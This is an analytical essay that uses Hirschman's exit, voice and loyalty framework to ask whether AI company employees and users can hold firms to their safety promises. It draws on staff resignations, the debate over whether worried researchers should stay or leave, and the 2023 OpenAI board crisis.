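# Can employees' and users' loyalty to stated values discipline AI companies on safety?

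## Exit, voice and loyalty, and what would count as discipline

Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable general AI models, publish statements about safety, such as OpenAI's charter, Google's AI principles and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In these, they say what they will build, what they will refuse to build and when they would stop. The promises are largely voluntary, and the companies can change them. Still, many employees took their jobs partly because of these promises, and some users choose a chatbot for the same reason.

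Employees and users have some power over an AI company because it needs their work and their money. If it breaks its word, they can complain or leave. But attachment to a company with admirable values may also make them slow to do either, in which case the values protect the company from that pressure. The evidence on which of these happens runs from 2018, when thousands of Google employees petitioned against a Pentagon contract, to December 2026, and includes staff letters, resignations, dismissals and boycotts. The usual vocabulary for discussing it comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

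### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman starts from an organisation in decline, such as a firm whose product gets worse, a school that teaches less well or a party that drifts from its programme. Members who notice can leave, which he calls exit, or try to change the organisation without leaving, which he calls voice. Customers exit by buying elsewhere and employees by resigning, while voice ranges from a word with the manager to a public petition. Managers can learn from either. When sales fall or employees resign, managers have to work out the cause for themselves. People who use voice explain what is wrong, but this takes effort, and managers can ignore them if doing so has no consequences.

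Exit works only where managers feel the loss. Hirschman's thinking began with the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even as shippers switched to lorries. The state covered the railway's deficits, so losing customers did not worry anyone. The shippers who switched were also the ones who would otherwise have complained the most.

That last detail became the book's central problem. When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying, but when quality falls, the first to leave are often those who cared about quality most, if they have a better alternative. The parents who care most about schooling take their children out of a declining state school, and the school loses the people who would have attended its meetings. Its managers may then face less pressure than they did before the decline.

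Loyalty keeps unhappy members inside an organization longer than self-interest would suggest, and they spend that time trying to put things right. The demanding members are therefore still there while voice has a chance to work. Yet much of voice's influence comes from the possibility of exit. Managers have little reason to act on a complaint once they are sure that the critic will never leave. Loyalty therefore helps up to a point, beyond which members lose their leverage.

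One of Hirschman's cases that closely fits AI companies is the organisation whose harms reach everybody, including people who have left. A member cannot escape these harms by leaving, and he may reason that the organisation would behave even worse without him. Hirschman noticed that this reasoning becomes more persuasive as the organisation deteriorates, which makes it harder to leave.

In an article first published in 1974 and again titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) judged that he had been too timid about voice. He wrote that customers leave when a food loses its flavour but protest when it endangers health, and that the same difference holds between ugly cars and unsafe ones. When the public interest is at stake, people often find the effort of protest rewarding, so they are less tempted to leave it to others. Voice also matters more when producers do not yet know how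 to make the product well, because a complaint gives them detail that a silent departure does not. This applies to AI safety, where Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

If Hirschman is right, disputes over AI safety should produce many petitions and letters, as well as quiet departures. But if people find signing rewarding in itself, a long list of names is weak evidence that the signatories would give anything up.

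The same article contains two warnings about exit. First, customers who move back and forth between equally unsatisfactory suppliers discipline none of them, because each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Researchers who move among AI companies could likewise discipline none of them. Second, managers sometimes prefer exit to voice. Hirschman says Fidel Castro let disaffected Cubans emigrate because he would otherwise have had to keep them under permanent police surveillance. An AI company may likewise face less internal opposition once its sharpest critics resign.

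### A company that wants to skip a test

In a hypothetical case, a company gains 50 units by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. Each employee who resigns over the decision reduces that gain by 2 units through hiring expenses, delay and lost knowledge. Twenty-five resignations would cancel the gain, so managers who care only about the total would run the test only if they expected more than 25.

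Suppose the managers expect exactly 25 departures. Loyalty to the company is attachment to the organisation, its leaders, colleagues or product, whatever the company does. If that attachment stops ten of the 25 from resigning, the expected cost falls to 30 and the company skips the test. Loyalty to the values is attachment to what the company says it stands for. Perhaps ten other employees would have accepted a skipped test elsewhere, but took this job because the company promised to run it, and would resign if it broke that promise. With the original 25, the managers would then expect 35 departures at a cost of 70, so the company runs the test.

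While the company keeps its promises, the two loyalties are hard to tell apart, because both sorts of employee work hard, turn down other offers and defend the company to their friends. The difference appears when the company departs from what it said, and many people will feel both loyalties at once.

The managers' decision depends on how many people they expect to leave. If 35 would leave but the managers expect ten, they skip the test and lose 70 to save 50, and they still release the model untested. Voice can correct their guess if people use it before the decision and the managers believe them.

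The order of departures also matters. Suppose 40 employees care enough about testing to eventually leave over it, and the company loses 2 units of value for each one who leaves but gains 50 by skipping a test. If 20 leave when it skips the first test, it loses 40 and still comes out ahead. When the same choice comes up a year later, the company stands to lose only 40 even if all the remaining 20 threaten to leave, so it can skip the test again. Had the first 20 stayed and all 40 made the threat together, it would have stood to lose 80. This example illustrates Hirschman's case for loyalty. It also illustrates his worry, because the joint threat works only if managers believe that people who stayed last time will really leave this time.

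These quantities can vary. If a rival is about to release a similar model, an early release might be worth 100 instead of 50, and at a loss of 2 per departure, it would take more than 50 departures to outweigh the gain. Losing one engineer who understands the training system may hurt the company more than losing a dozen recent hires. Employees who stay can also affect the decision by criticising the company in public. If 30 of them do so and each causes 0.5 of harm, they add 15 to the company's losses, and 18 departures are then enough to outweigh a gain of 50. Each user has less effect. If the company loses 0.01 for each cancelled subscription, it takes more than 5,000 cancellations to outweigh the same gain.

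Pay also affects how many employees resign, regardless of their loyalty. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments over several years. If an employee has a grant of 400 shares that vests equally over four years and she resigns after the first, she keeps 100 and forfeits 300. When the company's value is climbing quickly, those 300 can matter far more to her than her salary. The 100 she keeps also give her a reason to want the company to do well after she leaves.

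Hirschman's book treated exit as fairly easy unless loyalty held people back. He corrected this in the later article, using the example of a firm that has spent time and money training a specialised supplier and would have to start again with another. He thought that when leaving means losing a large investment like this, voice becomes relatively more attractive. Unvested shares should have the same effect, as long as objecting does not put them at risk too. They also make motives hard to judge, because an employee who stays after a broken promise may believe in the company or may be waiting for shares to vest. Hirschman suggested that every "political animal" is part ideologue and part reward-seeker, and the same is probably true of many AI researchers.

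### What the companies promised

People can threaten to leave over a broken promise only if they can tell that the company has broken it, and some companies' documents make this much easier than others do.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying the promise required judging which rivals were value-aligned and how close they were to AGI, so an employee would have struggled to prove a breach at any given time. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's newer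 principles drop the promise.

Google's AI principles, also from 2018, were easier to check because they listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google has since revised the principles.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind when it released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. A rewrite in February 2026 loosened the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

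The July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, gives staff a formal role in enforcement. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are; before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to them. Hirschman called arrangements for handling recurrent friction inside an organisation "institutionalized voice". Such channels make it easier to object, but the company chooses who receives the objections and limits what staff can object to by deciding what they are allowed to know.

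### Telling discipline from coincidence

Staff or users discipline a company when they make it act differently than it otherwise would have and give up something it values in doing so. Many responses to pressure don't meet this definition, so the first step is to establish what changed.

Sometimes a company changes only its wording. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually removed "safely", according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). A concession that consists only of wording is the weakest kind, because a company can easily edit a sentence in either direction. Published wording still has some value to critics, who can quote it later.

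A change of procedure goes further, because it alters who must approve a release, what the company has to disclose or who can demand a review. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the authority to request external review of the company's risk reports. Such a rule may one day stop a release, but the company could also follow it faithfully for years and still release every model on the planned date.

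The strongest evidence of discipline is a decision that loses the company money or slows it down, such as a cancelled contract, a delayed model or computing power moved from products to safety research. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause is a change in a decision, and it is likely to reduce revenue for a company that sells access to its models.

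Whether such a change lasts is a separate question, and on 5 December the pause was only five days old. Even a long-standing commitment can mislead. OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival stood for about eight years, during which OpenAI never stepped aside for anyone. Better evidence of durability is that a company kept its commitment when doing so meant giving up something substantial, preferably after the press had lost interest and the original objectors had moved on.

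The company might have done the same thing anyway. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that also proposes principles for AI legislation and describes the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. A company that wants such legislation has its own reason to act before the law requires it. Staff opinion may have mattered as well, but we cannot tell how much from the announcement alone.

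If the test in the invented example also protected the company from a botched release that would cost it 60, the company would run the test even if no employees were likely to leave. A petition that happened to arrive the week before would then look as if it had worked. The case for staff influence is much stronger when managers had put a contrary plan on record, reversed it soon after the objection and had no other obvious reason to do so. It is stronger still if a competitor in the same market that faced no protest went ahead with a similar plan, though few real episodes offer all of this evidence.

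Threats of resignation may often work even if a long list of public resignations changed nothing. If managers run a safety test because they expect 35 people to resign otherwise, nobody resigns, nobody writes a letter and no newspaper has a story. Public resignations come disproportionately from cases in which managers did not believe the threat or did not mind it. Evidence that threats worked therefore has to come from internal messages, court documents and the testimony of people who were present.

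## Should worried employees stay and argue, or leave and warn the public?

An employee who believes her company is breaking its word can threaten to resign, but she loses that threat once she leaves. Whether to threaten to resign or actually do it became a public argument in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

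Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

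So two colleagues who both thought the danger was real made opposite choices. That autumn the blogger Scott Alexander defended choices like Hubinger's in *Against SURA* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that worried staff should stop building now and warn the public.

### The case for staying

Alexander applies the label to three demands: companies that take alignment seriously should stop even if their rivals carry on, countries should restrict AI even if others do not, and employees should quit. The last demand covers employees who work on safety as well as those who make models more capable, even if they think their company is better than its competitors.

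In a later reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to. His second is a pause that the most "alignment-pilled" companies arrange among themselves. He means the companies most convinced that alignment is hard and urgent. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause keeps telling an exasperating opponent that the proposal is for a mutual pause, in which China and the United States would both slow the training of new models while people kept using existing ones.

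Scott Alexander thinks a global pause will probably not happen. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out his argument before attacking it. Plan A is to work for the pause, which needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying that nobody is cheating. Plan C is everything else, and it needs companies full of people who care about alignment. Alexander thinks that a large share of the futures that go well do so through Plan C, and that telling those people to quit ruins it for a slightly better chance at Plan A. He suspects that telling them to quit damages Plan A too.

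In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin lays out the steps of Plan C. The safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Somebody inside has to recognise when that point has come, persuade the executives to pause, and then do the safety work. An employee who left in 2026 could do none of this. Alexander also argues that insiders have changed these companies before.

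Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if it happens. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 60% if the leading companies still employ their cautious staff and 50% if those staff have left. If the cautious staff stay, the overall chance of survival is 67%. If they all resign, and the publicity raises the chance of a pause to 25%, it is about 61%. The resignations would have to raise the chance of a pause to almost 38% for humanity's chance of survival to be as high as if the staff had stayed.

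The answer depends heavily on how much good the cautious staff do by staying. If the chance of survival without a pause is 60% when they stay and 58%, rather than 50%, when they leave, then the same mass resignation is very slightly better than staying.

### The case for leaving

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is stop and tell others to stop, and you need a very good reason to do anything else.

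He agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, but he doesn't think it's obvious that each person should do both. Some people can campaign for a pause while others prepare for its failure, just as a town can have both fire inspectors and firefighters. He thinks it might well wreck Plan C if every cautious employee left, but he is unsure what effect one more departure would have. He still expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance.

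This complaint is fair, because the calculation above compares everyone staying with everyone leaving, while each employee decides only for herself. If 50 cautious colleagues remain, her departure may do little harm, and her testimony is still valuable. This reasoning becomes dangerous only if all 50 colleagues also follow it and leave in the same month.

In posts that paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and conclude that they must build the technology themselves. According to Stanciuc, he said that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and that his colleagues' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it. He did not accuse them of faking that work. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

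Researchers at several companies can use the reasoning Coxon describes at the same time. Each can point to the others as the reason to continue, and each may be sincere. If one of them resigns, it isn't clear that the rest will slow down.

### Who takes the empty desk

If Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher of similar skill within two months, it loses about two months of one person's work from a departure like Coxon's. The argument from replaceability is that an employee's contribution, good or bad, is the difference between what she does and what her replacement would do.

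If a worried employee quits, the company will probably replace her. People usually offer this as a reason to stay, but it also reduces the good she can do by staying, since her replacement would presumably do most of her safety work too. The argument favours staying only if she is easy to replace as an engineer but hard to replace as an objector. That is plausible, because a company can test for programming skill at an interview but has little reason to look for applicants who might obstruct a release.

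Suppose six people on a team of ten would refuse to approve an untested model, and three of them resign in protest. If the company replaces them from a pool of applicants in which one in five would refuse, the new team will have an average of 3.6 people who would. The team is as large as before and roughly as productive, but the cautious members have lost their majority. Hirschman's school parents had the same effect when they left, except that a company also replaces the people who leave.

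This effect could be weaker if the leavers are so skilled that the team slows down for a year, or if the protest makes recruitment harder. The example also assumes that cautious people stay cautious after years at the company, which may not be true. And the effect should vary by job. People who want the company to slow down gain from even a short gap when a pretraining researcher leaves, because that person was making its models more powerful, but they lose work they want done when an alignment researcher leaves. Alexander's definition of SURA treats both departures alike, which makes the position easier to attack.

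*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, studies a similar problem among shareholders and customers. In its model, companies can produce cleanly or dirtily. Clean production costs more, and dirty production harms outsiders. Some people are socially responsible, meaning they give some weight to everyone else's welfare in their decisions, and the rest care only about themselves. Managers choose whichever technology maximizes their company's market value. Responsible investors can sell their shares in dirty companies, responsible customers can boycott them, or shareholders can vote on which technology the company uses.

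Selling shares in dirty companies works by lowering the share price. When responsible investors sell, other investors have to hold the shares, and because they dislike risk, they want a discount before putting more of their money into one kind of company. Some managers clean up their companies to escape the discount. But the discount also attracts investors who do not care about the harm, and their buying keeps the price from falling as far. Boycotts have the same problem, because they make dirty goods cheaper, which leads other customers to buy more.

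Suppose a company is worth 100 if it is dirty and 90 if it is clean, and being dirty does 30 of harm to outsiders. If responsible investors sell their shares to selfish ones, the company's value falls to 95. That is still more than the 90 it would be worth clean, so the manager keeps it dirty, even though cleaning up would cost 10 and prevent 30 of harm.

Now suppose the shareholders vote on whether the company should go clean. Someone who owns a thousandth of the company loses 0.01 if it does, while society gains 20. Even if she weighs other people's welfare at only a hundredth of her own, that gain is worth 0.2 to her, twenty times her loss. She votes for clean production, and if shareholders like her hold most of the votes, the company goes clean. If dirty production did only 5 of harm, cleaning up would cost society more than it saved, and she would vote against it.

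When most investors are socially responsible, voting produces the best outcome for society and exit does not. When most are selfish, voting leads to the wrong choice and exit is more effective, though it still generally falls short of the best outcome. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales also find that a person's own incentive to join a boycott or sell shares may not match what is best for society. With voting, the two match as long as investors spread their money widely.

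### What staff can do without a vote

This favours staying only if employees' voice binds managers, because voice in the model means a binding vote. An employee letter has no such force. If 60% of a company's staff sign a petition against releasing an AI system, the executives can still release it. Employees can try to persuade them and can threaten to leave, but the threat of leaving is weak in the model. Alexander himself later proposed that AI staff form unions.

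A shareholder vote might not help them anyway. The good result depends on each shareholder having little at stake in any one company, but AI researchers can have most of their wealth in their employer. If caution reduced the value of a company by $10 billion, an employee who owned 0.01% of it would lose $1 million, and she might hesitate to vote for caution even if she cared a great deal about the rest of humanity.

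In another respect, the comparison with investors understates the effect of employees leaving. New buyers fully replace the investors who sell, because one investor's money is as good as another's, but a researcher who knows why the last training run failed takes that knowledge with her. Staff who quit should therefore put more pressure on a company than shareholders who sell, especially where skills are scarce.

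A company has a further reason to worry about losing people who believe in it. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak described it in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), a paper mostly about schools, charities and public services. In their model, a worker's effort raises the chance that a project succeeds. The employer cannot observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Some workers also value success for its own sake if they share the organisation's mission.

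If success is worth *V* to the employer and *m* to the worker, the employer's best bonus in the simplest version of the model is (*V* − *m*)/2. The more the worker cares about the mission, the less the employer needs to pay her to try hard. But the bonus falls by only half of *m*, so she still works harder than a colleague who does not care about the mission.

If *V* is 100 and effort becomes steadily more tiring, the chance of success as a percentage equals the bonus plus *m*. A worker with no interest in the mission is offered a bonus of 50 and succeeds half the time, which leaves the employer 25 on average. A worker who values the mission at 40 is offered a bonus of 30 and succeeds 70% of the time, which leaves the employer 49 on average, almost twice as much.

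If the company then does something that reduces the value of the mission to her from 40 to 10, it has to raise the bonus to 45. Even with the larger bonus, its projects succeed only 55% of the time, and it keeps about 30. It has lost almost 19 per worker who believed in the mission, even though no one has resigned. This gives an AI company that recruits on its safety promises a reason to keep them, even when it can fill every vacancy. But Besley and Ghatak also noted that workers who joined for one mission may resist any change to it, including a good one.

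A company that expects to gain 30 per worker from breaking its promise will accept the loss of 19. A disappointed believer's other options also matter. In Besley and Ghatak's account, organisations with different missions compete for the workers who fit them best. If every leading AI company has given up the same promise, none of them offers a better fit. Coxon, who thought neither of his employers was acting responsibly, said he was leaving the industry.

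Staff may also disagree about what the mission is. A faster training schedule reduces *m* for an employee who joined to make AI development slow and careful, but may increase it for one who joined so that a careful company would develop advanced AI first.

### "Better us than a rival"

Buterin's essay is mainly about that second employee. He has admired Alexander since his teens, which gives the essay a rather pained tone. He compares Plan C with the cruder view, common among American technologists, that the United States should build powerful AI quickly because it is the good side. Plan C is more thoughtful and regretful, but he argues that both amount in practice to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and therefore we should accelerate.

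His objection rests on the rule that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, which he says he learned partly from Alexander's own essays. Open debate meets this standard because it generally favours people who are right, while violence doesn't because it works equally well for anyone. Racing to build superintelligence before the bad guys looks more like violence, since every participant can think of himself as the good guy. If they all follow the plan, they create the race that each says he fears.

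Alexander replied with analogies in which he favours a bargain that binds everybody but does not think the better side has a duty to surrender if the bargain fails. He thinks war is evil but would not ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons but would not want one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He dislikes much about both American parties but still supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates Twitter but stays on it so that bad people do not dominate the conversation.

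Ben Pace, another LessWrong writer, thinks these comparisons leave out what is peculiar about AI, because Ukraine's army does not endanger all human life by existing. In his version, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. He tells similar stories about a country that races to be able to threaten human extinction before a worse country can, and about a lethally addictive social network whose founders plan to make it safe once everyone has joined.

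Pace is right that the lesser evil in his examples is itself a source of the catastrophe, which is mostly not true of Alexander's examples. But two of Pace's stories, the Mexican and nuclear cases, are set up in ways that favor his side. In both, the government has already stopped the first villain, whereas Alexander's worry is a rival nobody has stopped. The government making the choice can also arrest people, while an AI researcher can only resign.

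His last example avoids both problems. An employee's company works on AI safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. The company then starts building one too, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly better at safety. The employee must decide whether to stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Someone who took a job because of a company's stated values is in a similar position. The example shows how "better us than a rival" can lead her far from what she signed up for without any single step that looks like a betrayal.

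The argument may still justify speeding up in some cases. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company wins the race and 20% if the careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the total risk is 15%. If one team's work raises the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the risk falls to 14.9%. But the same work may also speed up the whole race and leave everyone less time for safety research. If that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total becomes 15.1%, which is higher than it was without the team's work. Alexander's opponents stress this second effect, and part of Mowshowitz's reply is about the time that progress in capabilities uses up.

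The size of the lead also matters, because Plan C uses it as time for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent strategy in much the same terms as Plan C and lists several points in its favour, including that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success brings influence over policy. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. If that is right, employees who justify years of acceleration by the pause at the end should expect that pause to be very short.

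### Would anyone listen?

The case for leaving depends on the second half of SURA. A researcher who resigns quietly loses her influence inside the company without gaining any outside it. If she speaks out, she might persuade voters and politicians, and Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that speaking out works.

People are likely to believe an employee who quits to warn the public. Huamani notes that when AI companies talk about the dangers of their products, sceptics suspect them of trying to make the products seem all-powerful. Someone who gives up a well-paid job is harder to suspect of this. According to paddo, Coxon left before his first Anthropic shares vested, and he denied that the fears he described were a marketing stunt. Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

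Attention is different from persuasion, though. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. The complaint is a little harsh, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban. But only governments could impose one, and a frightened reader cannot do much with the suggestion alone.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) disagrees with some people who worry about AI and also worry about the public, whose reaction they see as powerful and unpredictable. She does not think involving the public is very dangerous, and she considers the harm from regulating AI too much tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also does not expect that a world that stopped AI would forget to start again. She compares that fear to being on fire and refusing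 to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again. A badly aimed warning would do little harm if she is right, but if she is wrong, resignations could lead to clumsy rules that hinder careful companies more than careless ones.

Employees who stay can also affect how far a warning spreads. Paddo thinks the thread spread as far as it did because people still working at the companies confirmed it. This is one blogger's explanation, but it fits Mowshowitz's claim that the two strategies can help each other. Someone who has left can say things that an employee would find awkward to say first, and an employee can then confirm them.

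### A pause that can end

Alexander's definition of SURA includes the phrase "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that the better proposals do have a plan. He wants a leading company to announce that it has stopped research on making models more capable. The company would halt at least its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments too, and would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others did not follow, it would resume training.

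This goes further than the pause Anthropic announced on 30 November, which concerned the general release of advanced models, but it is much milder than asking everyone to stop work. A company that keeps selling its existing models keeps its income, so the pause costs less and staff need less leverage to obtain it.

Alexander treats asking companies to promise to stop if their rivals do as easier than asking them to stop first. Irving disagrees. A company that makes this promise must later interpret ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, reason about their motives and then act, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Stopping first is simpler, and the company can define the pause to suit its own teams, then adjust the definition over time so that others can join.

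The difficulty remains, because somebody must still decide when the others have failed to respond, and a company that is losing ground will be tempted to decide early. But its training runs stay off while it decides, whereas under a conditional promise they would continue.

Such a pause would also reduce the company's lead. If CA23's estimate is correct, a company that waited three months for an answer could lose first place, and with it the position that Plan C depends on. Alexander would presumably consider that a serious loss, but Coxon might accept it to find out whether anyone else was willing to stop.

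The proposal gives an employee a more definite request than "be careful". She can ask executives to commit to a pause on stated terms, and tell them in advance that she will leave if they refuse. That way she keeps her leverage while she argues, and if she resigns, the public learns exactly what the company turned down.

### Where the two sides differ on facts, and where on ethics

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Alexander thinks a global pause is unlikely and Plan C is reasonably promising. Some of his critics think alignment is nearly hopeless during a race, in which case a cautious employee inside a company protects very little. Mowshowitz respects this view but isn't convinced. The two sides also make different guesses about how long the leading companies will stay ahead, who will replace the employees who leave, and whether public warnings make a pause more likely. Evidence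 could change any of these opinions. For instance, a company's hiring records would show whether it replaced employees who left in protest with people less inclined to protest.

Employees who stay and those who leave disagree less about the level of danger than one might expect. Hubinger kept working despite an estimate of the danger that most people would see as a reason to stop at once.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. One is whether a person may help build something that could kill everyone if her help makes that outcome slightly less likely. A strict deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, would say no. Mowshowitz does not consider himself a deontologist, but racing to superintelligence looks wrong to him in this way. Alexander uses his analogies to argue that decent people accept lesser evils all the time.

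Another question is whether the people at risk should have a say. Coxon's complaint that private companies should not decide this alone would still apply even if Anthropic's estimates were perfect and its staff extremely careful.

Buterin's argument is partly ethical, since it claims that people should act on rules that everyone could follow. It also raises the factual question of whether the other companies, or China, would respond to restraint with restraint of their own. Someone who is sure they would not may still accept his rule, but will expect to give up much more by following it.

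Whether an employee should stay depends first on her ethical views. If she believes that taking part is wrong in itself, she should leave, even if the company replaces her with someone reckless. If she judges by consequences, she has to ask what she has changed by staying, and a pretraining researcher will usually find that harder to answer than a colleague who tests models for danger.

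## The view that loyalty protects the company

An employee who stays at an AI company because she believes in its promises also helps make it more successful through her work. She reassures friends who think the company is dangerous, and she may take its managers' side when somebody tries to restrain them. Some critics think this support outweighs whatever she achieves by objecting. If they are right, admirable values make a company harder to hold to account, because its staff will defend it.

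The most dramatic evidence comes from OpenAI, where nearly all employees threatened to leave in November 2023. The threat worked within days, but they aimed it at the board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples.

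The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman came out slowly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, testified at the 2026 trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Another director, Helen Toner, testified that no single event had caused the dismissal and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

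According to PYMNTS, Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Most employees would have known little of this on the weekend of the firing.

They saw disorder. The board made chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her within two days with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. On Sunday, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team "together with colleagues" at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

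On Monday a letter went round the staff, and Sutskever's name was among the signatures. The signatories told the remaining directors to resign and reinstate the two men. Otherwise, they warned, they might follow the two men to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for everyone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* counted nearly 500 names from a staff of more than 700. By the end of the day there were 747 names from a staff of 770, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

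Altman returned to OpenAI five days after the board fired him. Courthouse News reported that three of the four directors who had voted against him resigned. According to Fortune (2023), Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, later said an independent review had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety.

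Given that finding, it is too simple to describe the crisis as a conflict between safety and profit. But a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it will struggle to enforce a safety promise, whatever its reason for firing him. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI at the time, worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra.

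### Why almost everyone signed

Money is the first explanation outsiders give. In 2023, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. At the 2026 trial, Joshua Achiam, a long-serving employee, confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). By then OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, roughly ten times the 2023 figure. If he held the same fraction of the company in 2023, his stake would have been worth about $1 million, which is still a lot to lose.

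Yet money doesn't easily explain why Sutskever helped start the process. He put his stake at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he presumably had far more to lose than most of the people who signed.

Trust in Altman may also explain it, and many junior employees probably did trust him. But trust cannot have been necessary, because Murati signed too, and she later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She and Sutskever were among the best-informed people at OpenAI, and they wanted him back despite what they knew.

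The board's silence explains more, because employees could see the damage from the firing but not the reasons for it. Even an employee who cared only about safety could reasonably conclude that the directors were incompetent, which is what the signatories told them. On this account, the staff were badly informed rather than blinded by loyalty, and far fewer might have signed if the directors had published a few examples from Sutskever's memo.

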